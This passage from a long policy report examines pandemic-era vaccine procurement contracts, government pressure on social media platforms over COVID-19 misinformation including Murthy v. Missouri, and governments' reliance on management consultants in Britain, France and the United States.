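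Poorer countries could pay less than the United States and still get a worse deal. They ordered later and had fewer doses to choose from. They had no share in the factories and could not make foreign manufacturers prioritize their orders. Johnson & Johnson's contract barred South Africa from restricting exports of the company's vaccine, while a South African plant was filling vials for other countries.

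### The European Union's contracts

The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) found that the European Commission had little leverage when deliveries fell short, even though it was buying vaccines on behalf of 27 countries. It also found that by November 2021 the Commission had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses, about ten for every resident, at an average price of about €15 a dose.

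The EU started late. Britain set up its vaccine taskforce on 17 April 2020 and the United States announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May, but the EU set up its procurement board only on 18 June. The British and American teams included experts in supply chains. The Commission had not considered which skills its negotiators needed, and they concentrated on price, liability and delivery schedules without studying the companies' production networks. Companies' bid scores poorly predicted how well they later delivered.

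AstraZeneca had agreed to supply the EU with 300 million doses, but it delivered only 30 million of the 120 million due in the first quarter of 2021. Britain had secured priority in four of its first five vaccine contracts. The EU had no such clause and no specific remedy for late delivery, so it sued in Brussels. In June the court found that AstraZeneca had intentionally breached the contract by keeping two factories, one at Oxford and one in the Netherlands, for British orders. It ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by 27 September or pay €10 for each missing dose, up to €500 million.

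The Commission and AstraZeneca agreed on a new delivery schedule in September 2021, and the Commission dropped its claim for compensation. The Commission had shown that a court would enforce even a vague promise, but the ruling came after the worst of the shortage. Extra deliveries from Pfizer did more than the ruling to make up the shortfall. The EU's later contracts were stricter, and four of them entitled it to discounts if deliveries were late.

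Because Pfizer had been reliable, the EU came to depend on it. In May 2021 the Commission signed a contract with Pfizer and BioNTech for 900 million doses, with an option on another 900 million. The Financial Times reported that the price rose from €15.50 to €19.50 a dose. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had conducted the preliminary talks herself, bypassing the joint negotiating team. When the auditors asked for records of those talks and the scientific advice behind them, the Commission provided none.

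### What the EU's courts decided

In July 2024 the EU's General Court ruled on two cases, one brought by members of the European Parliament and the other by private citizens, over access to the vaccine contracts. The Commission had published them with large parts blacked out. The court found that the Commission had not shown how wider access to the clauses on compensation would harm the companies' commercial interests. It also found that the public needed the names of the EU's negotiators to check for conflicts of interest. But it accepted some of the Commission's claims of commercial confidentiality and let other redactions stand.

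The New York Times brought a separate case over text messages between von der Leyen and Bourla, which the Commission had refused to release, saying it did not have them. In May 2025 the General Court annulled that refusal because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it could not find the messages or whether someone had deleted them. The public does not know whether the messages dealt with price or other terms. They might have been harmless, but the auditors had no other record of how the EU's largest vaccine contract came about.

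### What the vaccines were worth

The vaccines were cheap compared with the harm they prevented, whatever the companies' bargaining power. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), Juan Camilo Castillo, Amrita Ahuja and colleagues estimated that the capacity to make 3 billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 a course. Governments were paying $6 to $40 a course. The first Pfizer doses for the United States cost $39 a course, less than 1 percent of the estimated value.

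The first doses go to the people most at risk, so an additional order is worth less per dose than the average. Castillo and his co-authors estimated that a further billion courses of annual capacity would be worth between $576 and $989 a course. Even so, Pfizer's price was only 4 to 7 percent of that. No company could charge for the whole benefit, because several other vaccines were close behind and the company would have to deal with the same governments afterwards.

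These figures suggest that a few weeks' delay cost the public far more than a few extra dollars on the price. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja et al., 2021) recommends that governments pay directly for factory capacity and carry most of the risk of failure, while keeping some reward for speed. Moderna's contract, with its milestone payments and $3 bonus, came close to this.

### The Baltimore plant

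But a government can pay for a factory and still not get usable doses. In 2012 the US government chose Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. In 2020 the government placed a $628 million order, mostly to reserve space there. Emergent then used the plant to make the main ingredient for both Janssen's and AstraZeneca's vaccines.

FDA inspectors had found problems at Emergent's plant in April 2020, and in June an Operation Warp Speed official warned that it lacked enough trained staff. GAO found that the Defense Department was still lending Emergent quality-control staff in March 2021. They were due to leave in mid-February, but the government extended their stay to mid-April because Emergent had not finished hiring.

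In March 2021 Emergent discovered that it had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining enough for about 15 million doses. The government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of the plant and moved AstraZeneca's production out. Manufacturing stopped in April and resumed that summer. The government ended its contract with Emergent in November 2021. A House investigation later found that material for nearly 400 million doses had gone to waste, though regulators cleared some of the plant's output.

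Officials could see inside this factory, unlike Pfizer's, and knew it was short of staff, but they had no other plant that could take over quickly. Emergent's contract had shortened the wait for a substitute on paper, but a plant that has never made a product in bulk needs trained workers and practice before it can serve as one. The United States still had enough vaccine for its adults that spring because Pfizer and Moderna were using other factories.

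### The 2025 cancellations

In May 2025 the Health Department cancelled awards worth more than $700 million for Moderna's work on vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic flu. In August it said it was winding down 22 other mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to safer and broader kinds of vaccine. The department let some late-stage contracts finish.

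Pfizer and Moderna were due to supply 400 million of the 487 million doses the government expected by the end of May 2021. Without them, the country would have depended on Janssen, which relied heavily on the Baltimore plant. In another pandemic, companies could still make mRNA vaccines because they have kept their factories and commercial products. But a company that had developed its vaccine without American money could insist on the kind of contract Pfizer got in 2020, with no officials in its factories, no fixed price for further orders and no fallback licence. If other kinds of vaccine took months longer to develop, the government would also have less reason to refuse a high price.

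Other funders may get those rights instead. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, agreed to help pay for the final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. In return, Moderna promised to reserve a fifth of the vaccine's manufacturing capacity to supply poorer countries at affordable prices.

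## Social media platforms and pandemic misinformation

By early 2021 the US government had Covid vaccines available, but many Americans were unsure about taking them, and much of the argument was taking place on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Health agencies could not see most of what spread there. They could not remove it either, because the First Amendment protects most speech, including much false speech, from government restriction. They also needed the companies to show users official advice.

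Facebook had no contract with the government, as the vaccine makers did, and no legal duty to act, as BP did after its oil spill. It could refuse to help, but it had a lot to lose by angering the officials who regulated it.

### Working arrangements

In 2020 the large platforms announced that they would apply their rules on false content to claims about the pandemic. A platform can remove a post, attach a warning to it, or demote it, which means showing it to fewer people. The companies had little medical expertise, so they relied on official guidance. Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, said in April 2020 that YouTube would remove content that went against the recommendations of the World Health Organization (WHO). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, promised the WHO as many free advertisements as it needed.

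The U.S. Supreme Court described how federal officials dealt with social media platforms during the pandemic in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the main legal case about these contacts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the platforms about new trends in COVID-19 misinformation and flagged example posts. White House officials urged the companies, publicly and privately, to do more about vaccine misinformation. Facebook worked with the CDC to update its list of false claims to remove.

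In 2021 the Virality Project, a coalition of outside researchers led by the Stanford Internet Observatory, also tracked claims about vaccines and sent reports to platforms and health officials. The journalist Matt Taibbi later published an email in which the project suggested that platforms might treat even true stories of side effects as a concern if the stories could discourage vaccination. The project replied that it had not asked platforms to remove posts about side effects.

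### What officials could not see

In March 2021 the Washington Post reported that Facebook was studying whether posts on its platform put people off vaccination. The White House badly wanted to know this, but learned of the study from the newspaper. Justice Samuel Alito (2024) quotes many of the resulting emails in his dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where he argues that officials broke the law. Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, wrote to Facebook under the subject line "You are hiding the ball". Facebook offered more data, but Flaherty said the data would not give officials the information they wanted.

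He kept asking how much content Facebook was demoting, how quickly, and how well it worked. In July Facebook told the press that it had removed more than 18 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation. That number does not measure how many people had already seen those posts or how many similar ones were still up.

Flaherty's suspicion had some basis. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents that a Facebook whistleblower had released. According to Tech Policy Press, they indicated that the company knew the problem was much bigger and harder to solve than it had publicly admitted. But Facebook may not have known the answer to the White House's main question, because a platform can easily count views but needs experiments to work out how many people skipped a vaccine because of a post.

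### What the companies had to fear

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Alito argues that relying on this protection makes platforms far easier to threaten than a newspaper, which a president cannot put out of business. Facebook also faced antitrust action, which Zuckerberg had called an "existential" threat, and wanted American diplomats to protect it from foreign regulators.

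Officials mentioned possible regulation and antitrust action while asking platforms for changes. In March 2021 Andy Slavitt, a White House adviser on COVID-19, told Facebook that officials were "considering our options on what to do about it". On 5 May the press secretary, Jen Psaki, asked platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and added that the president supported "a robust anti-trust program". The Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, said that "legal and regulatory measures" might be necessary, according to Reason's *The 5th Circuit Agrees That Federal Officials Unconstitutionally 'Coerced'*. On 16 July President Biden said that platforms were "killing people", and four days later his communications director said the White House was reviewing Section 230.

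Facebook asked how it could "get back to a good place" with the White House. In August it stopped recommending pages linked to accounts it had removed for COVID-19 misinformation, and it began demoting posts more strongly if fact-checkers rated them "Partly False" or "Missing Context".

Even a vague threat can influence a platform. Suppose that losing Section 230 would cost a platform $50 billion. If offending the White House raised the chance of that loss by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost would be $50 million, which is probably more than the company would lose by hiding some posts about vaccines. However, only Congress can change Section 230, and a company with so much at stake might comply with even a polite request.

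Facebook did not always do what the White House wanted. It told the White House that a popular Tucker Carlson video questioning the Johnson & Johnson vaccine did not qualify for removal, and demoted it instead. When Slavitt was angry that Facebook had left up a meme suggesting that vaccines might cause harm, an executive objected that removing it would intrude on free expression.

### The lawsuit

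In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies, claiming that they had coerced platforms into suppressing lawful speech about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not use threats to make it censor on their behalf, a distinction that is hard to apply. The government replied that its officials had only made requests and shared information. The platforms had their own reasons to limit misinformation, had started before the officials got involved, and often refused their requests.

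The trial judge, Terry Doughty, sided with the plaintiffs on 4 July 2023. He wrote that the case "arguably involves the most massive attack against free speech" in American history and banned many kinds of contact between agencies and platforms. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, narrowed his order but agreed that several agencies had coerced or "significantly encouraged" the companies. The Supreme Court put the order on hold that October while it considered the case.

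In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether officials had broken the law. Since the plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to something one of the officials did.

In the majority opinion, quoted at length in Techdirt's *Supreme Court Sees Through The Nonsense, Rejects Lower Courts' Rulings*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett found that the lower courts had not traced any removal to a particular official's request. She also thought many of Doughty's findings were "clearly erroneous". For example, he had cited a system for handling "censorship requests" at Twitter, but the record showed that Twitter had told an official how to report accounts after the official complained about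 an account impersonating the president's granddaughter.

Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against vaccine mandates, had the strongest claim. Facebook removed two of her groups in 2021 and restricted her personal page for 90 days in 2022. But the company had begun to act against her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC, and those contacts had mostly subsided by the time she sued. Alito thought the Court was asking too much of her. If pressure made Facebook tighten its rules, and Facebook then punished her under them, he saw no need to link each penalty to a particular email.

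The two opinions also conflict on when the pressure began. Barrett wrote that Facebook expanded its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. Alito cites an internal Facebook document that attributes a February rule change to "tense conversations with the new Administration". A House committee published the document only in May 2024. If both opinions describe the same change, either the contacts started earlier than the majority believed or Facebook's staff later misremembered the order of events.

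The emails strongly suggest that officials did more than pass on information, but they don't show that the White House ran Facebook's moderation. Pressure from officials most likely made Facebook's rules stricter in 2021 than they would otherwise have been, though nobody has established by how much.

### The settlement and Meta's retreat

On 26 August 2024 the Fifth Circuit (2024) cancelled the rest of Doughty's order and sent the case back to him. The same day Zuckerberg wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. He said senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta, Facebook's parent company, to censor COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and said he regretted not speaking out about it. He also wrote that the decisions to remove content had been Meta's own, so the letter gave some support to both sides of the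 case.

Meta dropped most of its COVID-19 rules in the United States in 2023. On 7 January 2025 it said it would end its American fact-checking program and rely on notes written by users, and it loosened its rules on several political subjects. Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Donald Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg during the election campaign, was about to take office. When a reporter asked whether the change was a response to his threats, Trump said "probably". Zuckerberg had earlier told colleagues that Facebook would regret giving in to pressure "from an administration in either direction", but the 2025 changes may have been a response to pressure from Trump.

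On his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order that accused the Biden administration of infringing Americans' free speech and told federal officials not to do so. The government was now defending a lawsuit, *Missouri v. Biden*, whose main claim it agreed with. In March 2026 it settled by accepting a court order that binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree*.

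The order bars these agencies for ten years from using threats of legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make five large platforms suppress protected speech. Particle News reports that it covers only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the two states' official accounts. The agencies can still tell a platform that a post is wrong. The order does not bind the White House staff, whose emails were the strongest evidence in the case.

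In May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) also settled a suit by Alex Berenson, a journalist and critic of the COVID-19 vaccines whom Twitter had banned in 2021. In the case settled in March, Doughty and the Fifth Circuit had both found that officials probably violated the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court undid those findings by ruling that the plaintiffs had no standing. The settlement ended the case without a final ruling on whether the officials' conduct in 2021 was legal. A future administration that wants to press platforms during an epidemic will find few clear limits.

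### When the official advice was wrong

Enforcing official guidance is risky when the guidance changes. Until 3 April 2020, the CDC advised healthy Americans not to wear masks in public, and then it recommended them. In March 2020 the WHO declared on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that this was wrong. On a literal reading of Wojcicki's rule, YouTube could have removed a video that spring for correctly arguing that the virus travelled through the air, because this contradicted the WHO.

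Facebook went further with the "lab leak" theory, that the virus escaped from a laboratory. It first demoted posts supporting the theory and then, from February 2021, removed them, although nobody could rule the theory out. An executive later explained that the company had been under pressure from the administration and others to do more. Facebook reversed the policy in May 2021. Alito points out that the FBI and the Department of Energy have since judged a laboratory origin more likely, though the department had low confidence in its view and other intelligence agencies leaned the other way.

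Some of the content the White House worried about was true. In March 2021 Facebook promised to remove groups and pages that disproportionately promoted sensationalised content about vaccine risks, but acknowledged that users' stories about themselves and their families were often true.

The companies needed some standard, and the CDC was right far more often than the people claiming that vaccines contained microchips. Their mistake was to use removal, the most drastic remedy, on unsettled questions. A company can easily withdraw a warning label when the evidence changes, but a deleted group may never re-form. After Facebook removed one of Hines's groups, only about a quarter of its members moved to a replacement, which Facebook also removed.

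### Did removing posts work?

Facebook announced in December 2020 that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the rule to vaccines in general. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, tracked 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They used a year of data from before the first removals to project what each kind of page or group would have done without the policy, and compared the projections with actual activity up to February 2022, including engagement (likes, shares, comments and other reactions).

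| | Posts, compared with projection | Engagement, compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% fewer | no clear change |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 68% fewer | 33% more |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 28% fewer | 22% less |
| Pro-vaccine groups | no clear change | no clear change |

Facebook removed 37 anti-vaccine pages and 28 anti-vaccine groups, along with 12 pages and 3 groups that supported vaccines. There were far fewer anti-vaccine posts afterwards, but total engagement with them was about the same as it would have been without the removals. Broniatowski and colleagues think people still wanted the content and Facebook's design helped them find it. A page's owners can run several groups, and the news feed favours posts that get a lot of reactions, so followers who lose one source soon find another. Links to less moderated sites such as Rumble and BitChute became about three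 times as common.

The study does not rule out a benefit. Its estimate for engagement with anti-vaccine pages ranges from 72 percent below the projection to 90 percent above it, and the 33 percent rise in anti-vaccine groups was not clearly different from the change in pro-vaccine groups. The projections are also based on a period before the United States began vaccinating people outside trials. The arrival of vaccines would probably have increased interest in arguments against them, so it is not surprising that posts alleging severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines became more common.

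Twitter's results look worse. It began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020, and in March 2021 it adopted a "five strikes" rule that ended in a ban. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets from 6.7 million accounts. The best-known American sceptics' share of the tweets fell, but the share from all sceptical communities rose from about 25 percent before the policies to about 60 percent by the end of 2022, and their tweets went from about one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200. Other users may have lost interest in the subject once vaccinated, which would have raised the sceptics' share whatever Twitter did. Twitter stopped enforcing the policy in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

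### The effect of true but misleading stories

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how such content affected people's willingness to be vaccinated. They showed vaccine headlines to a total of 18,725 participants in experiments and measured how the headlines changed their intentions. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links about vaccines, and combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who saw the link.

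On Facebook, links that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged vaccine-sceptical links, but far fewer people saw them. The unflagged links reduced intentions 46 times as much in total, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. More than 50 million people saw a single Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, notes that this was over six times the views of all the flagged links combined. In an exploratory calculation, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content.

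People do not always act on the intentions they report in an experiment, so the 3 million is a rough figure. Facebook also demoted links that fact-checkers flagged, which may partly explain why those links got so few views. Without the demotion, the ratio might have been much lower than 46.

Still, the finding makes the dispute over government pressure harder to resolve. Officials who wanted more people vaccinated had good reason to care about misleading but accurate stories, which probably did most of the damage, but a government also had the least right to suppress them. An agency could have answered the Tribune story by quickly and prominently publishing how many unvaccinated people of the doctor's age die in any two weeks, but it would still have needed Facebook to reach the same 50 million people.

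### Less data for outsiders

Outsiders could test Facebook's claims only with data that Facebook let them see. The data on its pages and groups came from CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts. Meta shut it down in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers more kinds of data in some respects, but researchers have to apply for access, and most news organisations do not qualify. Twitter ended free access to its data in early 2023 and began charging prices that few universities could pay.

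Research groups also came under legal pressure. Hines and another plaintiff sued the Stanford researchers and others in 2023, accusing them of helping the government censor. Mike Masnick of Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the court had dismissed the case, but by then Stanford had cut back its Internet Observatory, which had also faced congressional subpoenas.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers data for studying certain risks to the public, including risks to public health. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. The United States has no comparable law, so in another pandemic the CDC would again have to ask the companies what their users were seeing.

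## Management consultants doing government work

During the pandemic, consulting firms sold governments more ordinary help than Facebook, which controlled a network that health agencies could not have built. The firms counted masks, planned deliveries, ran meetings and wrote briefing notes, much as civil servants do every day. Governments hired them because they could not find enough people of their own in time. Critics say governments partly caused the shortage by outsourcing such work for years.

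### The hollow state and the consulting loop

The political scientists H. Brinton Milward and Keith Provan popularised the term "hollow state" for a government that pays for services but relies on outside organisations to run them. They studied publicly funded mental health care in American cities, which was provided mostly by non-profit agencies. In their comparison of four cities, patients did best in Providence, Rhode Island, where one strong agency coordinated the others and funding was stable, and Milward and Provan did not conclude that contracting out always fails.

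Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that organisations learn by doing, so a government that hands over its difficult projects stops learning and needs consultants again for the next one. Lord Agnew, a British minister, made a similar complaint in 2020, writing that relying on consultants "infantilises" the civil service because its best people miss the most challenging work.

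The argument has four steps, and any of them could fail in a particular case.

| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An agency contracts out work | Consultants replace staff | Consultants work alongside a growing staff |
| Its staff do not learn the work | The agency keeps buying the same task | Staff take over when the contract ends |
| Officials lose the ability to judge the work | They accept prices and results unchecked | They reject poor work or bargain down the fee |
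| The next emergency needs contractors | Officials say nobody inside can do the job | An in-house team does it |

Repeat hiring alone does not prove that one contract causes the next. A health ministry that has never employed epidemic modellers may contract out the modelling in two pandemics because it lacked the staff both times.

### Test and Trace in England

The British government created NHS Test and Trace in May 2020 to test people for COVID-19 and trace their contacts. It relied on consultants to build its organisation quickly, according to *Test and trace in England* (2021), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. In November 2020 managers planned to cut the number of consultants, but the number rose, and in April 2021 consultants made up 45 percent of central staff.

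| Date | Consultants |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | 2,164 |
| February 2021 (peak) | 2,586 |
| April 2021 | 2,239 |
| January 2022 | 1,476 |
| May 2022 | 580 |

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, heard that the test and trace service's consultants cost an average of about £1,100 a day. The highest rate was £6,624, according to HFMA's *MPs call for test and trace improvements*. The committee told the service to "wean itself off" consultants.

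The firms' main advantage was that they could send hundreds of people at once. Officials could have done much of the work if there had been more of them. Dido Harding, who ran the service, told MPs that getting permanent civil servants into post had "actually been quite hard to do", according to Civil Service World's *Test and trace*. The auditors heard that low civil service salaries and a planned merger into a new agency were putting people off. Officials could not so easily have done the work of software engineers, data scientists and cyber security specialists, because the civil service had few of them.

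The government probably kept some of the consultants' skills. In July 2021 a minister agreed a plan to recruit civil servants to replace the consultants, and by May 2022, 78 percent of the consultants had left, according to the UK Health Security Agency (2022), which had taken over the service. The agency expected to keep about 100 technology consultants into 2023. But free mass testing in England ended in April 2022, so some jobs disappeared without civil servants learning to do them.

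The committee also found "no clear evidence" that the scheme had reduced infections, according to ITV News' *Covid* (2021). This finding is a weak argument against the consultants in particular. The agency put their cost at £145 million in 2020–21, about 1 percent of the £13.5 billion that Test and Trace spent that year. Many people with symptoms never asked for a test, and only 43 percent of people with symptoms said they fully isolated. Better management might have helped with both problems, but neither was mainly due to the consultants.

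### The French Senate inquiry

On 5 March 2020 an official in the French health ministry told colleagues that Citwell, a logistics firm, could start work the following Monday. The official expected to pay €50,000 for a system to manage mask supplies and 15 days of help with it, but Citwell's work went on for months. The government placed at least 68 pandemic orders with consulting firms, worth €41.05 million, according to *L’influence des cabinets de conseil sur les politiques publiques*, the French Senate's summary of its 2022 inquiry. In a sample of five firms, a consultant cost an average of €2,168 a day.

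Citwell organised the supply, storage and distribution of masks, and later worked on gowns, intensive-care drugs and vaccines. Accenture designed information systems, including the one for the health pass. McKinsey worked on the vaccination campaign from November 2020, comparing ways to distribute doses and producing daily progress figures. The ministry's own staff could hardly have set all this up so fast.

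Some of the work needed no rare expertise. McKinsey supplied a "liaison agent" between the ministry and Santé publique France, the state's public health agency, for €169,440 over about three months. Consultants ran briefings at 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., and the agency's staff asked them to stop checking in the afternoon on slow tasks set that morning.

It is hard to tell whether officials learned anything, because the consultants worked inside the ministry's teams. Some had ministry email addresses, and they wrote documents under the ministry's logo. The senators complained that this made it impossible to separate the firms' contribution from the officials'. They wanted to ban consultants from using government logos and to have each ministry map its staff's skills.

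Olivier Véran, the health minister, defended the cost as moderate. He counted 54 orders worth €26.79 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The same newspaper later reported that the ministry signed only eight new contracts, worth €1.4 million, in the first eight months of 2022. The ministry's staff may have taken over the work, or the pandemic may have created less of it.

The inquiry found better evidence of lasting dependence in computing. France expected to pay two firms €82 million between 2017 and 2026 for help managing its road speed cameras. That was enough time for the government to train its own staff.

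### McKinsey in the United States

On 19 March 2020 an official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) asked to hire McKinsey within 24 hours. The contracting officer did no market research, and the VA signed a $12 million contract the next day. The Air Force then cited the VA's price to justify paying McKinsey $12 million as well, although nobody had properly checked that price. Within weeks McKinsey had $40.6 million in federal contracts awarded without competition, according to ProPublica's *How McKinsey Is Making $100 Million (and Counting)*.

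The VA wanted McKinsey to model how the epidemic might develop and provide data on hospitals outside the VA system, which the VA said it could not do itself. More than three weeks later, McKinsey had not yet analysed the VA's nursing homes or rural facilities. Its slides had a placeholder where regional figures on medical supplies should have been, while nurses were warning of shortages. McKinsey said it did the analyses as data became available, and the VA said the firm was meeting the terms of its contract.

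Consultants also joined a federal task force seeking medical supplies. A federal official told ProPublica that the consultants struggled with procurement rules, and that career staff had to reject what seemed like every other offer they forwarded. McKinsey denied that it had vetted offers. In Miami-Dade County, the budget director, Jennifer Moon, complained that five consultants were doing work she had been doing herself. They cost $142,000 a week, more than the combined annual salaries of the two employees who had been helping her.

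Much of what the consultants learned stayed with McKinsey. The firm generally keeps anonymised work from its projects for later teams to use, and VA officials cited its COVID-19 data as one reason to hire it. Each contract therefore made the firm more useful to the next client, as BlackRock's earlier work had done at the New York Fed.

ProPublica blames decades of cuts to the civil service for this dependence. That explanation fits Moon's overworked office better than the VA, since a hospital system seldom needs epidemic modellers. Heavy contracting can also work well. NASA spent almost $850 million of its $1 billion budget on contractors in 1961, but it had its own engineers to judge the contractors' work, and it put people on the Moon eight years later.

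### Consultants and hospital efficiency

These cases come from emergencies that journalists and politicians chose to investigate, so they may be worse than average. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, by Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, covers nearly all of England's acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run general hospitals, over the four years to 2012–13. It uses an index that compares each trust's costs with the national average for the same mix of treatments, which is set at 100.

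Trusts that spent more on consultants had higher costs, even after adjusting for size, teaching status, location and the previous year's costs. Each £100,000 of consulting fees was associated with a rise of about 0.1 points on the index and, on a second measure, with about £880 of extra costs. By the second measure, the average trust, which spent £1.2 million a year on consultants, had extra costs of about £10,600 a year on top of the fees.

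The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The average trust spent about £325 million a year. If 0.1 points means 0.1 percent of a trust's costs, the loss is about £325,000 for each £100,000 of fees, which is hundreds of times the other estimate.

Struggling hospitals might be more likely to hire consultants. In the study, however, inefficiency did not clearly predict consulting spending, while earlier spending did predict later inefficiency. The study covers only four years, and its spending figures combine very different projects. Patients' ratings of their care were no better or worse where trusts spent more.

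Later work by the same group gives the consulting loop mixed support. Trusts that used consultants heavily tended to keep hiring them, according to the University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS*. But trusts with more managers used consultants the most, and one would expect the opposite if a shortage of managers drove the hiring. Habit or good salesmanship may explain the hiring better. The tendency to keep hiring was weaker in trusts that had more consultants on their own staff.

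None of this measures what consultants are worth in an emergency, when a hospital or ministry may gain more from speed than it loses in efficiency.

### The case for temporary help

Permanent staff cost money between emergencies. Suppose a specialist costs the government £100,000 a year, including pension and overheads, and a consultant costs £1,100 a day, or £242,000 for 220 working days. If the government needs the specialist for only one year in ten, the consultant costs £242,000 a decade and the employee £1 million. The employee is cheaper only if there is useful work for more than about five months of every year. Keeping 2,500 such specialists idle would cost £250 million a year.

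But employees need not be idle between emergencies. The British government has a Complex Transactions Team of 39 commercial specialists who help departments negotiate ordinary deals. During the pandemic the team supported the production of ventilators and the start of daily testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025). Some people have proposed a reserve corps for AI emergencies, which would also spread the cost because its members would have other jobs. The sum above also leaves out the cost of delay, which can be far more than a salary.

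Temporary labour can also sit idle. Test and Trace's contact tracers and call-centre staff, many of whom worked for contractors, were busy for 49 percent of their paid time in January 2021 and about 11 percent in February.

Some outsiders did very well. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, led the UK Vaccine Taskforce for several months in 2020 and brought in people from industry to work with civil servants. The taskforce secured the delivery priority that the EU lacked, and Britain was the first country to authorise Pfizer's vaccine. Bingham worked for the government, though, so she bargained against drug companies and had no consulting contract to extend. The government later moved the taskforce's work to other bodies, and she criticised it for losing the expertise.

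In the auditors' 2025 survey, 86 percent of the 48 officials who answered the question called consultants valuable, but the survey went to commercial teams and people responsible for hiring consultants. The auditors recommend that each contract specify which skills the civil service should learn and how. Otherwise the government will "risk paying twice for the same advice", as Jones, a director at the audit office, writes in *How can government get the best value from using consultants?*

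### What replaced the consultants

Britain built an in-house alternative to consultants, the Government Consulting Hub, which opened in May 2021 with 70 to 100 staff. It advised departments, helped them find skills elsewhere in government and collected consultants' work so that others could reuse it. The government closed the Hub in January 2023 to reduce the number of civil servants, and dropped its central controls on consulting spending the same year.

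Labour took office in 2024 and promised to halve government spending on consultants. Since November 2024, a minister has had to approve any consulting contract above £600,000 or longer than nine months, according to the UK government. Figures conflict on whether spending has fallen. The government says it cut more than £600 million in 2024–25. The Financial Times found a fall of only 14 percent in departments' accounts, according to GB News' *'No care for taxpayers!' Labour accused of 'losing grip' on consultant spending*. Data from the research firm Tussell show that central government's consulting bill rose by more than £150 million in Labour's first year, as Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *Why Labour can't kick Whitehall's consultancy habit*.

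Government spending on consulting is hard to measure, partly because firms now sell advice, project management and temporary staff in one package, and departments disagree about how much of it is consulting. For 2022–23 the auditors found four totals, from £1.34 billion to £2.23 billion. MPs warned that departments could meet their targets by relabelling the spending, according to Civil Service World's *MPs express doubts over plan to halve consultancy spend*. Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *Big Four scoop £1.5bn in government contracts despite Labour's pledge* that the four largest accounting firms won over £1.5 billion in public contracts in roughly the first nine months of 2026, more than in the same period a year earlier. Some of that may be for work other than consulting.

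The government is also trying to train its own staff, partly by paying outsiders. In August 2026 ministers agreed £456 million of training contracts linked to a new National School of Government and Public Services, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers agree £456m contracts for civil service training* (2026). That month the Cabinet Office also hired a consulting firm for £1.7 million to help with civil service reform, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office signs up ‘AI-led’ professional services firm* (2026).

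France kept its in-house consultancy and expanded its role. The agency took its current form in 2024 and has 55 specialists. Together with a unit that controls procurement, it helped to cut state consulting spending by €191 million between 2021 and 2023, according to the British auditors. At the Senate's average price of €1,528 a day, that would buy about 125,000 days of consulting, while 55 people can supply about 12,000 days a year. Ministries must have done most of the remaining work themselves, gone without it or bought it under another name. Germany's public consultancy, with more than 900 staff, could replace far more outside consulting.

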